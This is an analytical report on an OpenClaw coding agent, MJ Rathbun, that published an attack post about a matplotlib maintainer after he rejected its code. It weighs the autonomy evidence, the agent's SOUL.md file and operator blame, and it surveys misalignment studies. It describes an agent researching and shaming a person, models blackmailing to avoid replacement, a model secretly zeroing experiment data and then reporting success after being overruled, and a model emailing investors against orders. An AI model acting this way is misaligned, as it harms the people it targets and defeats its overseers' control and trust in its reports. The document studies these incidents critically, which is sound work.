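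He remained worried about how chatbots would read the attack post. A person who found it might ask him about it or look up the thread, but on The Shamblog he wondered what would happen if a future employer asked ChatGPT to review his job application and it reported that he was a prejudiced hypocrite. He tried asking several chatbots to research his case, but they often ended the conversation, which left open what they would report about him if they finished reading. He attributed this to their safety filters. Readers suggested a more likely cause, at least for Anthropic's models: people had scattered refusal-triggering text over the agent's pages.

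## Did the agent act on its own?

Shambaugh thought it probably did. In his fourth post on The Shamblog, written after the operator's statement, he weighed three explanations and put odds on them:

- The agent researched, wrote and published the attack post without the operator ordering or approving it (75%).
- The operator directed the attack, either by ordering it or by seeing it happen and approving it (20%).
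- There was no agent, only a person posing as one, who wrote the post or had a chatbot write it (5%).

Shambaugh based these figures on his own judgment and did not calculate them. He was also the target of the attack, though he had read more of the record than almost anyone else.

The figures depend on how he distinguished a prompted attack from an autonomous one. In his second post on The Shamblog, he counted the attack as prompted by a human if the operator had told the agent in SOUL.md to retaliate against people who crossed it. In the fourth, he counted the agent as autonomous even if the operator had deliberately written a combative SOUL.md. An order to retaliate is more specific than a combative persona, but there is no sharp boundary between them, and someone who defined autonomy more narrowly could accept all of his evidence and still put the odds of it well below 75%. Within the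 autonomous case, he gave no separate odds for whether the operator wrote the combative lines or the agent added them itself, though he suspected a mixture.

Most of the evidence Shambaugh listed counts heavily against a person posing as an AI, but it does little to show whether the operator ordered the attack, because it would be about as likely either way. Even if the evidence ruled out an impostor completely, the probability of an undirected attack would rise only from 75% to 79%, because the ratio between the probabilities of a directed and an undirected attack would stay the same.

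### Fifty-nine hours of activity

After Shambaugh asked for help studying the agent's habits, Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet showing how to extract its activity from GitHub. Shambaugh collected a fuller dataset and reported in his third post on The Shamblog that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, throughout the 59-hour stretch that included the attack post. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

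Activity at regular intervals for two and a half days, with no break for sleep, is good evidence that this was not one person typing. A team working in shifts could have done it, but that would be a lot of effort for small fixes to scientific software. An agent on a schedule would easily produce this pattern.

It is hard to tell from the record whether the agent acted undirected or had received a one-line order. The operator could have sent "write a post about this guy" in a private chat, which would have left no trace on GitHub, and the agent would then have carried on at the same regular intervals. The operator could also have uploaded the attack post by hand during an otherwise automatic stretch of activity. They later published their own statement on the same blog, which shows that they were able to post there.

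Shambaugh also tried to plot the agent's activity by time of day, which might have shown when a person was stepping in. He gave up because much of the activity was replies to other people, so the plot mostly showed when American GitHub users were awake.

### Style and speed

The attack post reads like the work of a language model. Shambaugh pointed to its dashes, bold type, lists, short lead-in questions and consistently serious tone. The operator's statement rambles, has spelling mistakes and uses the curly apostrophes that word processors insert, while the agent's posts use straight ones. This is decent evidence that a person typed the statement and a model generated the attack. But a model's style is much the same whether or not somebody asked it to write an attack, and a person could also have pasted the text in from a chatbot.

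Évelyne, a reader of The Shamblog, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the style. Évelyne thought the attack was too different in tone and concerns from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected that an operator role-playing as MJ Rathbun had taken the rejection personally and retaliated in character. Évelyne had also seen Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, lose track of much simpler stories. The tone did change, but the friendly post about the pull request was written before the rejection, when the agent had no reason to be hostile. The operator said they switched between models from several companies, so outsiders don't know whether Opus wrote the attack.

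Shambaugh argued that nobody could have done the research and written two posts of about 1,000 words each so quickly by hand. This is convincing if the work took two hours, as recorded in the agent's log. But GitHub's record shows only that it took at most about eight hours, and an angry person could do it in that time.

The details in the log are better evidence than the speed. When the shell could not find GitHub's program by name, Rathbun had to give its full location. Software running in the background often has this problem because it may start without the settings that a person's terminal loads. Someone who used the program by hand every day would probably have fixed it. A person faking the log could have made this up, but something so mundane would be an unlikely detail to invent.

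None of this shows whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent following orders would have run the same searches at the same speed. The log contains no mention of an instruction from the operator, but that is only slight evidence that there was none, because the agent was writing for the public and had no particular reason to credit the idea to someone else.

### The operator's conduct

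One line of the operator's denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

The operator's denial is weak evidence, because an operator who had ordered the attack would probably deny it too, both to escape some of the blame and to make the experiment look more impressive. In a confused comment on its website's repository, the agent also said that the guidance about arguing with maintainers came only after the incident. But it said in the same comment that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance, and Shambaugh advised readers not to give the comment much weight.

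He gave more weight to the apology. A troll who wanted a fight would have kept fighting, but the agent made no further attacks. This is evidence against the theory that an operator planned a campaign of harassment. It is much weaker evidence against the theory that an operator angrily ordered a single post, because that person would have wanted to get an apology out quickly after seeing how people reacted.

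The operator's account implies that they were reading at least some of the agent's messages. They wrote that the agent had told them about the negative feedback and that they had answered, "you should act more professional". That answer may have led to the agent's apology. Shambaugh had also thought that the operator must have been absent, because the attack post stayed up after the apology, but this exchange is evidence against that.

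Nobody claimed the agent for six days. Shambaugh listed this silence as a sign that the operator had directed the attack, since someone who regretted an accident would have spoken up sooner. But a careless operator could have stayed quiet just as long for fear of an angry crowd. Shambaugh also counted the operator's decision to come forward as evidence that the agent had acted without direction, and their anonymity as evidence against this. Either kind of operator, though, had reasons to come forward anonymously.

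### The RATHBUN token

As the story spread, someone launched a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN. Shambaugh described it as a chance for a pump-and-dump, in which promoters talk up the price of a nearly worthless asset and then sell. The operator could have staged the attack to make the name famous and sell coins bearing it.

The idea has some basis. In *About MJ Rathbun*, an undated page on the agent's website, Rathbun described exploring blockchain technologies and "earning cryptocurrency" to pay for further development and access to better models.

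But the timing fits an outsider better than the operator. The token appeared only after the story had taken off on Hacker News, when anyone reading the site could see the opportunity. An operator who planned the scheme would have had to foresee that the dispute would become international news, and would have had good reason to prepare the token in advance. The token therefore barely changes how likely it is that the agent acted on its own, unless someone connects the token's creator to the operator.

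Shambaugh's estimate that an undirected attack was nearly four times as likely as a directed one rests largely on the operator's word and the lack of an obvious reason to order it. The estimate is reasonable, because the agent did not need an order to publish something. It had a blog and instructions to post on it often, and its operator, by their own account, usually answered news of a comment with "you respond, dont ask me". But a person who trusts anonymous statements less than Shambaugh did could consider the two explanations equally likely without ignoring any of this evidence.

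### What the skeptics said

Some readers thought the public evidence showed nothing about autonomy. In a comment on Schneier's post, Daniel Feenberg wrote that nobody could know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt". He added that there was no evidence it had acted without supervision, and that an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can.

Feenberg was right about the prompt but wrong about supervision, because it is very unlikely that someone approved each step through three nights of activity. An unsupervised agent can still be carrying out an order, though, and only the messages it received would show whether this one was.

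Another commenter there, ResearcherZero, imagined a man who prompted the bad code, then prompted the rant to defend it, then generated a set of "behavioral instructions" to pass off as the agent's personality file, SOUL.md. No public evidence rules this out, as nobody has verified the file that the operator released. But the operator would have had to forge a document that makes them look foolish, when a blander one would have served them better.

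Clive Robinson, a third commenter, doubted that any major model of the time could have done this without some prompting from a user. Another commenter, Winter, replied that people with experience of OpenClaw considered it entirely possible. Willison had similarly said on 12 February that it looked to him like something an OpenClaw agent might do alone, but that it was "also trivial to prompt your bot into doing these kinds of things". Their views address Robinson's doubt about capability but don't establish whether this agent acted alone.

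The best skeptical argument came from a reader of The Shamblog who signed as "ag". Shambaugh had written that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if someone asked through their websites, whereas this agent had gone ahead. The reader replied that a person would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, not a manipulative hit piece. A model could easily agree to that and produce something very like the attack post. The operator would then have got a character attack after asking only for a protest, which falls between Shambaugh's first two explanations.

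### The Moltbook study

To support the impostor explanation, Shambaugh cited a Tsinghua University study, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), as estimating that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots. He added that it was unclear whether this meant people prompting their agents or doing something more manual. The study supports a narrower claim than the one he attributed to it.

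Li's method relies on OpenClaw's scheduler. Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits to the site, so an agent left alone should post fairly evenly, and a person prompting it should make the gaps less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An account with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

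Of the 55,932 accounts in the data, 9,838 had posted the five or more times needed to classify them. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as somewhere in between. Shambaugh's 54% is therefore a share of classified accounts rather than of activity, and the human-influenced accounts make up just under 10% of all accounts that posted. "Human-influenced" also includes real agents whose operators sometimes told them to post, so the label doesn't necessarily mean that a human was posing as a bot.

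Irregular timing is also poor evidence of a human. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, examined 100 of the most active accounts and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Their typical gaps were under four minutes, and one account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than anyone can type. The study's figures are not directly comparable with Li's, because it counted comments as well as posts and set a lower bar for irregularity. *Autoreflection* (2026) gives ordinary reasons why an agent's timing might be uneven: someone mentions it, a site limits its requests, its owner closes the laptop, or it checks the forum and decides not to post.

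Li had no accounts of known type to test the method on. Li mainly checked it against a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li took as confirmation that people were running them. The figure may only reflect which operators were paying attention. Li also attributed a later rise in regular accounts to their needing no manual help to return, which contradicts the claim that operators had to log their agents in again.

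The study offers little support for the impostor theory in MJ Rathbun's case. If anything, the regular activity Shambaugh described would put the agent toward the autonomous end of Li's scale, though he did not publish a score for it.

Another of Li's findings may help the skeptics more. Li traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and hostility to humans, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. If sensational agent behavior usually has a person behind it, 20% may be too low an initial estimate of the chance that a person directed the attack. But this finding depends on the same doubtful measure of timing, and operators on Moltbook competed for an audience, whereas MJ Rathbun had been sending small fixes to science projects.

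### The missing records

The agent's session transcripts would settle most of the question, because they should record what the operator wrote in the hours before the attack and whether the agent showed the operator a draft. But the transcripts are ordinary files on the operator's machine, so the operator could edit them before handing them over.

In his third post, Shambaugh asked for the history of SOUL.md. Earlier versions would show whether the operator or the agent wrote the combative lines, and whether anyone had deleted an instruction to retaliate before publishing the file. The operator said they did not know when two of those lines had appeared, which suggests that they kept no old versions. The transcripts might still show which edits the agent made, because they record its tool use and it would have used a tool to edit the file.

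The model providers' logs would be the most trustworthy evidence, since the operator could not alter them. A single request from around the time the agent wrote the post, containing SOUL.md and the recent messages, could show both the agent's persona and any order it had received. The operator rotated between models from different providers, which made a full history hard to assemble, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. But to find out whether the operator directed the attack, an investigator would need only the logs of the provider in use when the agent wrote the post. Nobody has publicly named that provider. Companies commonly delete such logs after a limited time, so they may well be gone by December 2026.

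Shambaugh put the GitHub activity data online for anyone to download, and copies of the posts and comments exist in many places. These public records show what the agent did, but not what its operator told it. No one has confirmed that any of the private records still exist.

### Does the answer matter to a victim?

Shambaugh came to think that whether a person ordered the attack matters less than people assumed, and called it "a distinction with little difference". If someone did, one person with a hundred agents could smear thousands of people. If nobody did, software that attacks people who obstruct it is in circulation. He is right about the immediate damage, because the same post appeared in search results for his name either way.

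The maintainer's experience suggests that whether the agent acted on its own matters more after the attack. He knew that an agent had written the post, so he did not fear an obsessive attacker, but he could not rule out a hostile person behind the agent. If the operator directed the attack, somebody did want to hurt him and could try again with a different agent or by other means. A victim would want to know whether this was the case when deciding whether to call the police or whether to feel safe at home.

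Shambaugh also argued that if an agent can drift into attacking someone by accident, a person could easily make one do it on purpose. That is sound, but if a person ordered the attack, it would show that a model will carry out such an order and would give no reason to think that agents attack people without one.

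## Why would a coding agent attack a person?

Shambaugh thought it most likely that nobody directed the attack. If so, something in MJ Rathbun's instructions, model or situation must have led it to respond to a closed pull request with 1,100 words about a stranger's supposed insecurity. If the operator did direct the attack, the agent was following instructions and there is much less to explain.

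The instructions are the best documented of these, because the operator released the agent's SOUL.md. The model that wrote the post is not publicly known. The operator said they switched between several, and the AI Incident Database lists only an "Unknown large language model". One reader of The Shamblog guessed "Qwen K2 Instruct", but that seems to combine the names of models from two Chinese companies.

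### How MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md differed from the default

OpenClaw's developers have reworded their default file more than once. The wording closest to MJ Rathbun's is in an undated copy, *SOUL.md*, in another project's documentation. OpenClaw's own *SOUL.md* is slightly shorter and has the same caution about public actions. The table compares the default with MJ Rathbun's file, which The Shamblog printed in full.

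| Subject | OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file | Likely source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone." | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | Operator or agent |
| Opinions | "Have opinions." | "Have strong opinions." | OpenClaw's paste-in prompt |
| Conflict | "You're allowed to disagree" | "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" | Operator or agent |
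| Criticism | No such line | "Call things out." | OpenClaw's paste-in prompt |
| Public actions | "Be careful with external actions (emails, tweets, anything public)." | No such line | Possibly the same prompt |
| Limits | Several rules on privacy and messaging | "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | Operator or agent |

Most of the swagger in MJ Rathbun's file was stock text. At least six lines closely follow the paste-in prompt in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, and the line about swearing has the same two examples. The guide is undated, so the operator may have found the prompt somewhere else, but the overlap is too close to be a coincidence.

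This helps explain a mix of styles that Shambaugh left unresolved. Some lines read like a model's writing while others had a person's spelling mistakes, and he counted the model-like lines as evidence that the agent had gradually edited itself. A single rewrite at a user's request explains those lines more simply. The pronouns also seem to be evidence of a rewrite. In the prompt, a user tells an agent, "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." In MJ Rathbun's file this became "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so." The agent is now "I", although most of the file addresses it as "you". A model could easily make that slip when turning a user's message into a rule for itself.

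The original line was about warning the operator. But MJ Rathbun spent its time answering strangers on GitHub, so "you" in the changed line could mean anyone it dealt with.

The prompt banned employee-handbook rules. That ban would also cover a caution about emails, tweets and anything public, so the rewrite may have removed the caution without the operator noticing. The file also lost the default version's reminder that the agent is a guest in someone's life.

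The paste-in prompt does not explain the "programming God" opening, "Don't stand down", or the line about championing free speech and the "1st ammendment". "Don't stand down" seems the most important. It applies when the agent is right or being bullied, but the agent has to judge whether either is true, and the "programming God" opening gives it little reason to doubt that it is right.

The instruction "Don't be an asshole" should have stopped the post. It may have failed partly because following it requires a moral judgment. MJ Rathbun described its post as resistance to discrimination, and people who believe they are resisting discrimination rarely think they are being assholes. An agent can follow the deleted caution just by noticing that a blog is public.

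Some readers considered the file malicious. One commenter on Hacker News read "You're not a chatbot" as an order to impersonate a human, but that line comes from the default version, and the agent's website described it as an AI. The writer Theahura, quoted in The Shamblog, called the file "a very tame configuration". That fairly describes its text, none of which concerns attacking anyone, but it doesn't account for the missing caution, which is harder to notice than an added insult.

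The agent could also have edited SOUL.md after the attack, because the operator did not release the file until about six days later. The line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you", which follows "Don't stand down", is what an agent might have written after the quarrel with matplotlib. In its log that day, the agent listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. If it saved that lesson to SOUL.md, the most incriminating line in the file can't have caused the attack, because it was written afterward as a result. The operator believed the line was older, but did not know when it had appeared.

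### From the rejection to the post

The operator had told the agent to set itself scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking GitHub for mentions. Shambaugh's comment therefore probably reached the model during one of these scheduled checks, along with the text of SOUL.md. When matplotlib's automated tests had failed earlier, the agent had fixed its code. This time Shambaugh objected to the contributor, so fixing the code would not help. The agent could drop the matter, argue, or ask its operator, who usually told it to respond on its own.

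Rathbun could research Shambaugh with the same GitHub program it used to submit code. Looking through a project's history is an ordinary part of fixing bugs, and Rathbun logged its search for Shambaugh's work alongside a routine check of the pull request's details.

The agent also had standing instructions to blog. According to the operator's statement on The Shamblog, it was to post frequently about its work, reflect on improvements and "document engagement on GitHub", because the operator wanted to read the blog "rather then getting messages". Writing about the rejection was therefore part of its job, and it only had to decide what to say. Another agent might have sent its progress report privately to its operator, but this one published it on the web, where the person it described could read it as soon as the operator could, or sooner.

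A Shamblog reader called snickerbockers suggested that the closing comment had pointed the agent toward its blog. Shambaugh had cited the agent's website as his reason for closing the request, and snickerbockers thought the agent tried to deal with the problem by adding a post there. That is possible, but the agent already had instructions to blog about everything, so it hardly needed the comment to prompt a post.

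The agent published the post with one upload command, and nobody read it first. Each of these steps is ordinary for an OpenClaw agent. Many other agents presumably had mostly the same setup, yet Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this one. This suggests that either something about MJ Rathbun was unusual or chance played a large part.

### Character, imitation, goal or drift?

Shambaugh thought the agent was acting out the role in its file. If so, its behavior should follow the file's wording, and a milder file should have led to a milder response. The log fits this explanation fairly well. Rathbun described the post as "calling out the gatekeeping", which recalls "Call things out", and its resolve to fight back resembles "Don't stand down". But the agent ignored much of the rest of the file, which called for brevity, wit and "Charm over cruelty". Following those instructions would have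 produced a single rude, funny sentence under the closed pull request, whereas the agent wrote a long, earnest denunciation.

Before the operator released the file, Shambaugh proposed a version of this theory in which even the default file could lead to an attack. He suggested on The Shamblog that an agent told to be helpful, opinionated and resourceful might take a rejection as an attack on its identity, and that an indignant blog post would be a resourceful, opinionated reply. This version predicts similar attacks from agents with ordinary files, so the lack of earlier cases is harder to explain.

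The agent's post belongs to a familiar genre. A commenter on Hacker News called furious posts about hypocritical and dictatorial maintainers "a time-honored tradition" of open source, and another blamed the quantity of Reddit in models' training text. If the agent was imitating such posts, its post should contain the genre's stock elements whether or not they suited the facts. It contains accusations of a double standard and a hidden motive, the phrase "little fiefdom", and an appeal to the community to choose a side. The public apology that followed is also standard in the genre. If imitation is the explanation, agents with quite different personalities should also write much the same thing when a rejection looks to them like discrimination.

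Another commenter in that thread offered a more sympathetic version of the imitation explanation. People value calling out hypocrisy and discrimination, and AI companies reinforce that value in training, so on this view the agent applied a decent principle to a situation it had misunderstood, and its mistake was more factual than moral. This view has some merit, since a critical post about a truly prejudiced reviewer could have been fair. But the agent also invented thoughts and attributed them to Shambaugh, which would have been unfair even if he had been prejudiced, and a better understanding of matplotlib's policy would not have excused it.

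The agent may have wanted its code merged, but that goal explains why the rejection mattered to it better than it explains the attack. If the agent chose actions likely to get the code merged, it should have aimed at the people who could reopen the request and given up once the cause was hopeless. It did post its link where matplotlib's maintainers would see it, and it planned to appeal to the others if Shambaugh did not yield. But insulting a reviewer is a poor way to get code accepted, and the agent could easily have moved on to another issue. In its log, the agent also wrote about a campaign for AI contributors in general, not just this one change.

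The operator preferred a fourth explanation, drift. In a passage that a Hacker News commenter quoted, the operator wrote that they had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that "some configuration drift occurred" there. The commenter thought this sounded like an excuse, but it was at least technically possible. In another Hacker News thread, a commenter described a website for a religion that Moltbook's agents had supposedly founded. The site offered a script that would rewrite an agent's SOUL.md and insert tenets, including "Serve Without Subservience". None of the tenets' wording appears in MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md.

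If the file had drifted, there should have been earlier, milder versions of it and messages announcing the edits, but the operator has released neither. Drift could explain only how a line got into the file, not why a model given that line wrote an attack, so drift is compatible with all of the other explanations.

The agent's personality file and the model's training data together seem to explain the attack best. The file made a fight a likely response to refusal, and the model had been trained on many examples of people fighting about open source. But the agent's later conduct makes this explanation less certain. After the operator told it "you should act more professional", it attacked nobody else, although it met more refusals and the released file still contained "Don't stand down". Either that five-word instruction outweighed the whole personality file, or the attack was an unlikely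 event that did not happen to recur.

### The blackmail experiments

Shambaugh compared the attack to an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a role in a fictional company and access to the company's emails, according to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of AI agents that cover up crimes. From the emails, the model could learn that its goal conflicted with the company's plans or that it was about to be replaced. In the best-known scenario, the emails also revealed that the person responsible for the replacement was having an affair.

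According to Willison, the researchers tested 16 models and found that models from every developer resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets in at least some cases. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a deliberately extreme variant, models could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert.

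The researchers built situations in which harmful behavior was the only way for the model to avoid replacement or reach its goal, and Anthropic itself called them contrived. A 96% blackmail rate in such a situation therefore doesn't show how often agents will blackmail people in real work. MJ Rathbun was under much less pressure than the models in these tests, since nobody had threatened to replace it and it had plenty of other code to fix.

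Publicity has since made the original scenarios less useful as tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of prompts meant to improve models' ethical reasoning, reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario on four models, for a total of 48 runs. The models refused, or ran out of space partway through a refusal. Newer models may behave better, or they may have learned the right answer to a famous test. The study concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

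Another common objection is that the models were only playing a part in a story. Anthropic's own researchers now largely accept that description. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, traced the blackmail to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When the model was put in charge of an email account, it apparently took its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do.

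In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, and much more often when it had another name. The good behavior that a company trains into a model seems to depend partly on the model playing the character the company trained. An operator who renames the model MJ Rathbun and gives it a new personality may therefore weaken that behavior. This might also explain why an agent would publish what a chatbot on a company's website would refuse to write, although nobody has tested this on the agent's model.

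An agent's behavior can still do harm if it comes from playing a part. Astral Codex Ten's essay *Moltbook* proposes setting aside whether the agents on that site mean what they post and asking instead what causes their posts and what effects the posts have. By that standard, the attack on Shambaugh was real enough, because it targeted a real person and strangers read it.

Kutasov and colleagues also showed that training can greatly reduce the behavior. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations cut the average misbehavior rate on three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has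 scored zero on the evaluation, as The Next Web (2026) reported.

MJ Rathbun's attack came four months after that release, so its models could have included a retrained Claude. Even a Claude model that never blackmailed anyone in the test could have made the attack, because a rejected pull request and a public blog are very different from the test's scenario about an engineer's affair. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

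### Tests closer to a rejected contribution

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the blackmail study, describes a scenario more like a dispute between colleagues. A model acted as the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It had objected twice to an experiment on ethical grounds. The project lead overruled it and restricted its right to post in the discussion channel. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the procedure did nothing, and then reported success.

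Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but many did so openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs. Like MJ Rathbun, these models had lost an argument to a person with the authority to decide it, and many did not accept the decision. However, they tampered with the work rather than attacking the project lead.

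Another of their scenarios is closer to the attack post, because the agent thought it had caught someone doing wrong and told others without asking anyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on a startup founder's laptop when it found signs that he was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run it emailed his investors to warn them, although he had told it to stop taking actions. The fictional founder was guilty, whereas MJ Rathbun was mistaken about Shambaugh. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model may be mistaken about whether someone has done wrong.

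The researchers adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. The study shows that current models will sometimes override people on moral grounds, but it does not measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

### Does a personality file change what an agent does?

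*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) tested this on OpenClaw itself by running 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One agent had the default files, four had different personality files (SOUL.md), four had different models, and four had different operating rules. The default agent and the four with different personalities all used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so differences between them should come mainly from SOUL.md.

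The differences were large. An agent called Oracle, whose file included an instruction to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one called Explainer averaged 261. The most relevant agent, Contrarian, had a debating personality and used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, against 11 for the default agent. Changing the model but keeping the default personality raised that figure to 20 at most, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

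So a few paragraphs of plain English can make an OpenClaw agent roughly three times as argumentative, at least by this measure. The measure is crude because it counts words such as "but" and "however", which polite people also use. Each personality had only one agent. The scheduled prompt also told these agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", which probably strengthened the effect. Contrarian hedged its claims more than any other agent, whereas MJ Rathbun's file forbade hedging.

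Arguing more is also very different from researching a person and publishing an attack on him, which none of these agents had a particular reason to do. The experiment could not test the operator's theory of drift, because Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit SOUL.md. They cited Shambaugh's account and wanted to prevent the same thing from happening.

Nobody appears to have published a test that reruns an agent with MJ Rathbun's file, or an experiment in which a maintainer rejects code because an agent wrote it. A researcher could fairly easily give several models either MJ Rathbun's file or the default one, close their pull requests with Shambaugh's comment, let them write to a private copy of a blog, and count the attacks. Repeating the test with "Don't stand down" removed, or with the caution about public actions restored, would show how much each line affects the number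 of attacks.

The experiment would have to be large, however. If this setup leads to an attack after one rejection in a thousand, a test with 20 runs would miss it 98% of the time, and a researcher would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. An attack that rare could still happen fairly soon once many agents are submitting code, which is a reason to doubt Shambaugh's suggestion that this one was a "predictable" result of a combative file. MJ Rathbun's file is famous because its agent attacked someone, and nobody knows how many agents with similar files did not attack anyone after a rejection.

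### Was it blackmail?

Blackmail is a kind of coercion in which the blackmailer threatens harm unless the victim does something, and the threat works only while the harm can still be avoided. Retaliation is harm in return for something the victim has already done. The models in Anthropic's scenario used coercion. Willison quotes the threat, which was to reveal the affair "if the replacement goes through". Kutasov and colleagues reproduce one model's reasoning that it should "leverage the compromising information", which was useful to it only while it stayed secret.

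MJ Rathbun published the post without first offering to keep quiet if Shambaugh reopened the request, and it did not offer to take the post down if he changed his mind. In its log, Rathbun listed making the post "a permanent public record" as an accomplishment, but a blackmailer would lose leverage by doing that. Rathbun also had no damaging secret, and relied on Shambaugh's public record and a theory about his feelings.

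The post was more than retaliation. The agent linked to it under the closed pull request and told Shambaugh to judge the code, not the coder, which was plainly a demand for different treatment. Anyone who read the next steps in the agent's log could reasonably have expected more posts if he held firm, but the agent did not address those plans to him as a warning. Its attempt seems best described as public shaming, which can push a person to change a decision without any threat.

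In a post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh accurately wrote that an AI had "attempted to bully its way into your software". In the summary above the post, he wrote that the case raised concerns about agents "executing blackmail threats", which takes the comparison with the experiment too far. The agent that attacked him and the models in the experiment all used information about a person against someone who stood in their way, but only the models in the experiment made a threat. They did so to avoid being shut down or to protect a goal they had no other way to protect. Lynch and colleagues write that the agent published its post about Shambaugh "to coerce him into reversing the decision", but the evidence for that purpose is less certain than their wording suggests.

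Why an agent attacks affects whether a maintainer can deter it. Maintainers who are known never to give in to threats leave a blackmailer with little to gain, so an agent that chose its actions for their results might not try. That reputation doesn't protect against an agent that imitates angry people or acts out a combative character, because such an agent may attack after a refusal even when it has nothing to gain.

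## How much blame does the operator bear?

In the anonymous statement of about 17 February, MJ Rathbun's operator admitted a good deal about how they ran the agent, but did not admit ordering the attack. They had told it to act as an "autonomous scientific coder" by finding bugs in scientific open-source projects, fixing them and opening pull requests. It also had standing orders to schedule its own work and blog about it. They gave it little other guidance, and by their own account their replies were five to ten words long. Shambaugh quoted some of these replies on The Shamblog, including "what code did you fix?", "respond how you want" and the usual "you respond, dont ask me".

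The statement's one apparent confession, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", is almost certainly a denial missing the word "not". Either the operator left the word out or Shambaugh dropped it when copying the statement. A confession would fit badly with replies such as "respond how you want", and The Decoder also read the passage as a denial. But the denial may be false, so anyone assigning blame has to consider more than one version of events.

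### Ordering, configuring and not watching

If the operator ordered the post, they are as much to blame as if they had typed it, and arguably more, since they then told the public that the agent had done it. They would not be much less to blame if they had asked only for a protest against discrimination and the model had turned that into a character attack, because they would still have let the agent publicly accuse a real person without reading what it wrote.

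Giving the agent a combative personality is a lesser fault, and its seriousness depends on which lines the operator wrote. Someone who pasted in a ready-made prompt to make an agent less bland was careless but hardly malicious toward maintainers. If the operator, and not the agent, wrote "Don't stand down", the fault is greater, because this agent regularly dealt with strangers and its rudeness would affect them, not just its owner.

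The operator still bears some blame even if, as they say, the file drifted after the agent joined Moltbook. They connected the agent to Moltbook, let it rewrite its own instructions and did not check the changes.

The operator's reply, "you respond, dont ask me", was worse than inattention. The agent was bringing comments to its operator, and the operator told it to stop. SOUL.md no longer contained the default caution about public actions, so these check-ins were one of the few safeguards left.

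In the operator's defense, reading everything an agent writes over three days and nights would remove most of the benefit of letting it work alone. But the operator could have let it fix code unsupervised and asked to see only the posts that named a person. The agent was offering minor fixes that maintainers hadn't requested, which had little benefit, so even a slight risk to strangers justified the effort of reviewing those posts.

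Mark, a reader of The Shamblog, summed up the operator's excuse as "I only pulled the trigger, but didn't look". Another reader, Criticas, disagreed and thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. Mark's comparison fits if the operator ordered a post without reading it, while Criticas's fits if the operator ordered nothing.

Luck complicates the judgment, because many other people were presumably running OpenClaw agents with just as little supervision, and their agents attacked nobody. Philosophers call it moral luck when two people are equally careless but only one of them has a victim. If blame should depend only on conduct, MJ Rathbun's operator deserves no more of it than those other people for anything done before the post appeared. After that, the operator had a duty to put things right, which the others did not have.

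### Six more days

The operator says they responded only by telling the agent "you should act more professional". The agent then ran for about six more days and kept sending code to other projects. Nobody posted a correction, and the attack post seems to have stayed online for most or all of that time.

The operator is at fault for leaving the post up, whoever wrote it. If the operator ordered it, they could have withdrawn it, and if the agent wrote it alone, they could have deleted it and stopped the agent. Even if there was no agent, the person posing as one left up an insulting and misleading post about a named man. To be at fault, the operator only had to know about the post and be able to act. By their own account they knew of the backlash, and they were able to act because they controlled the machine and later published their statement on the same blog.

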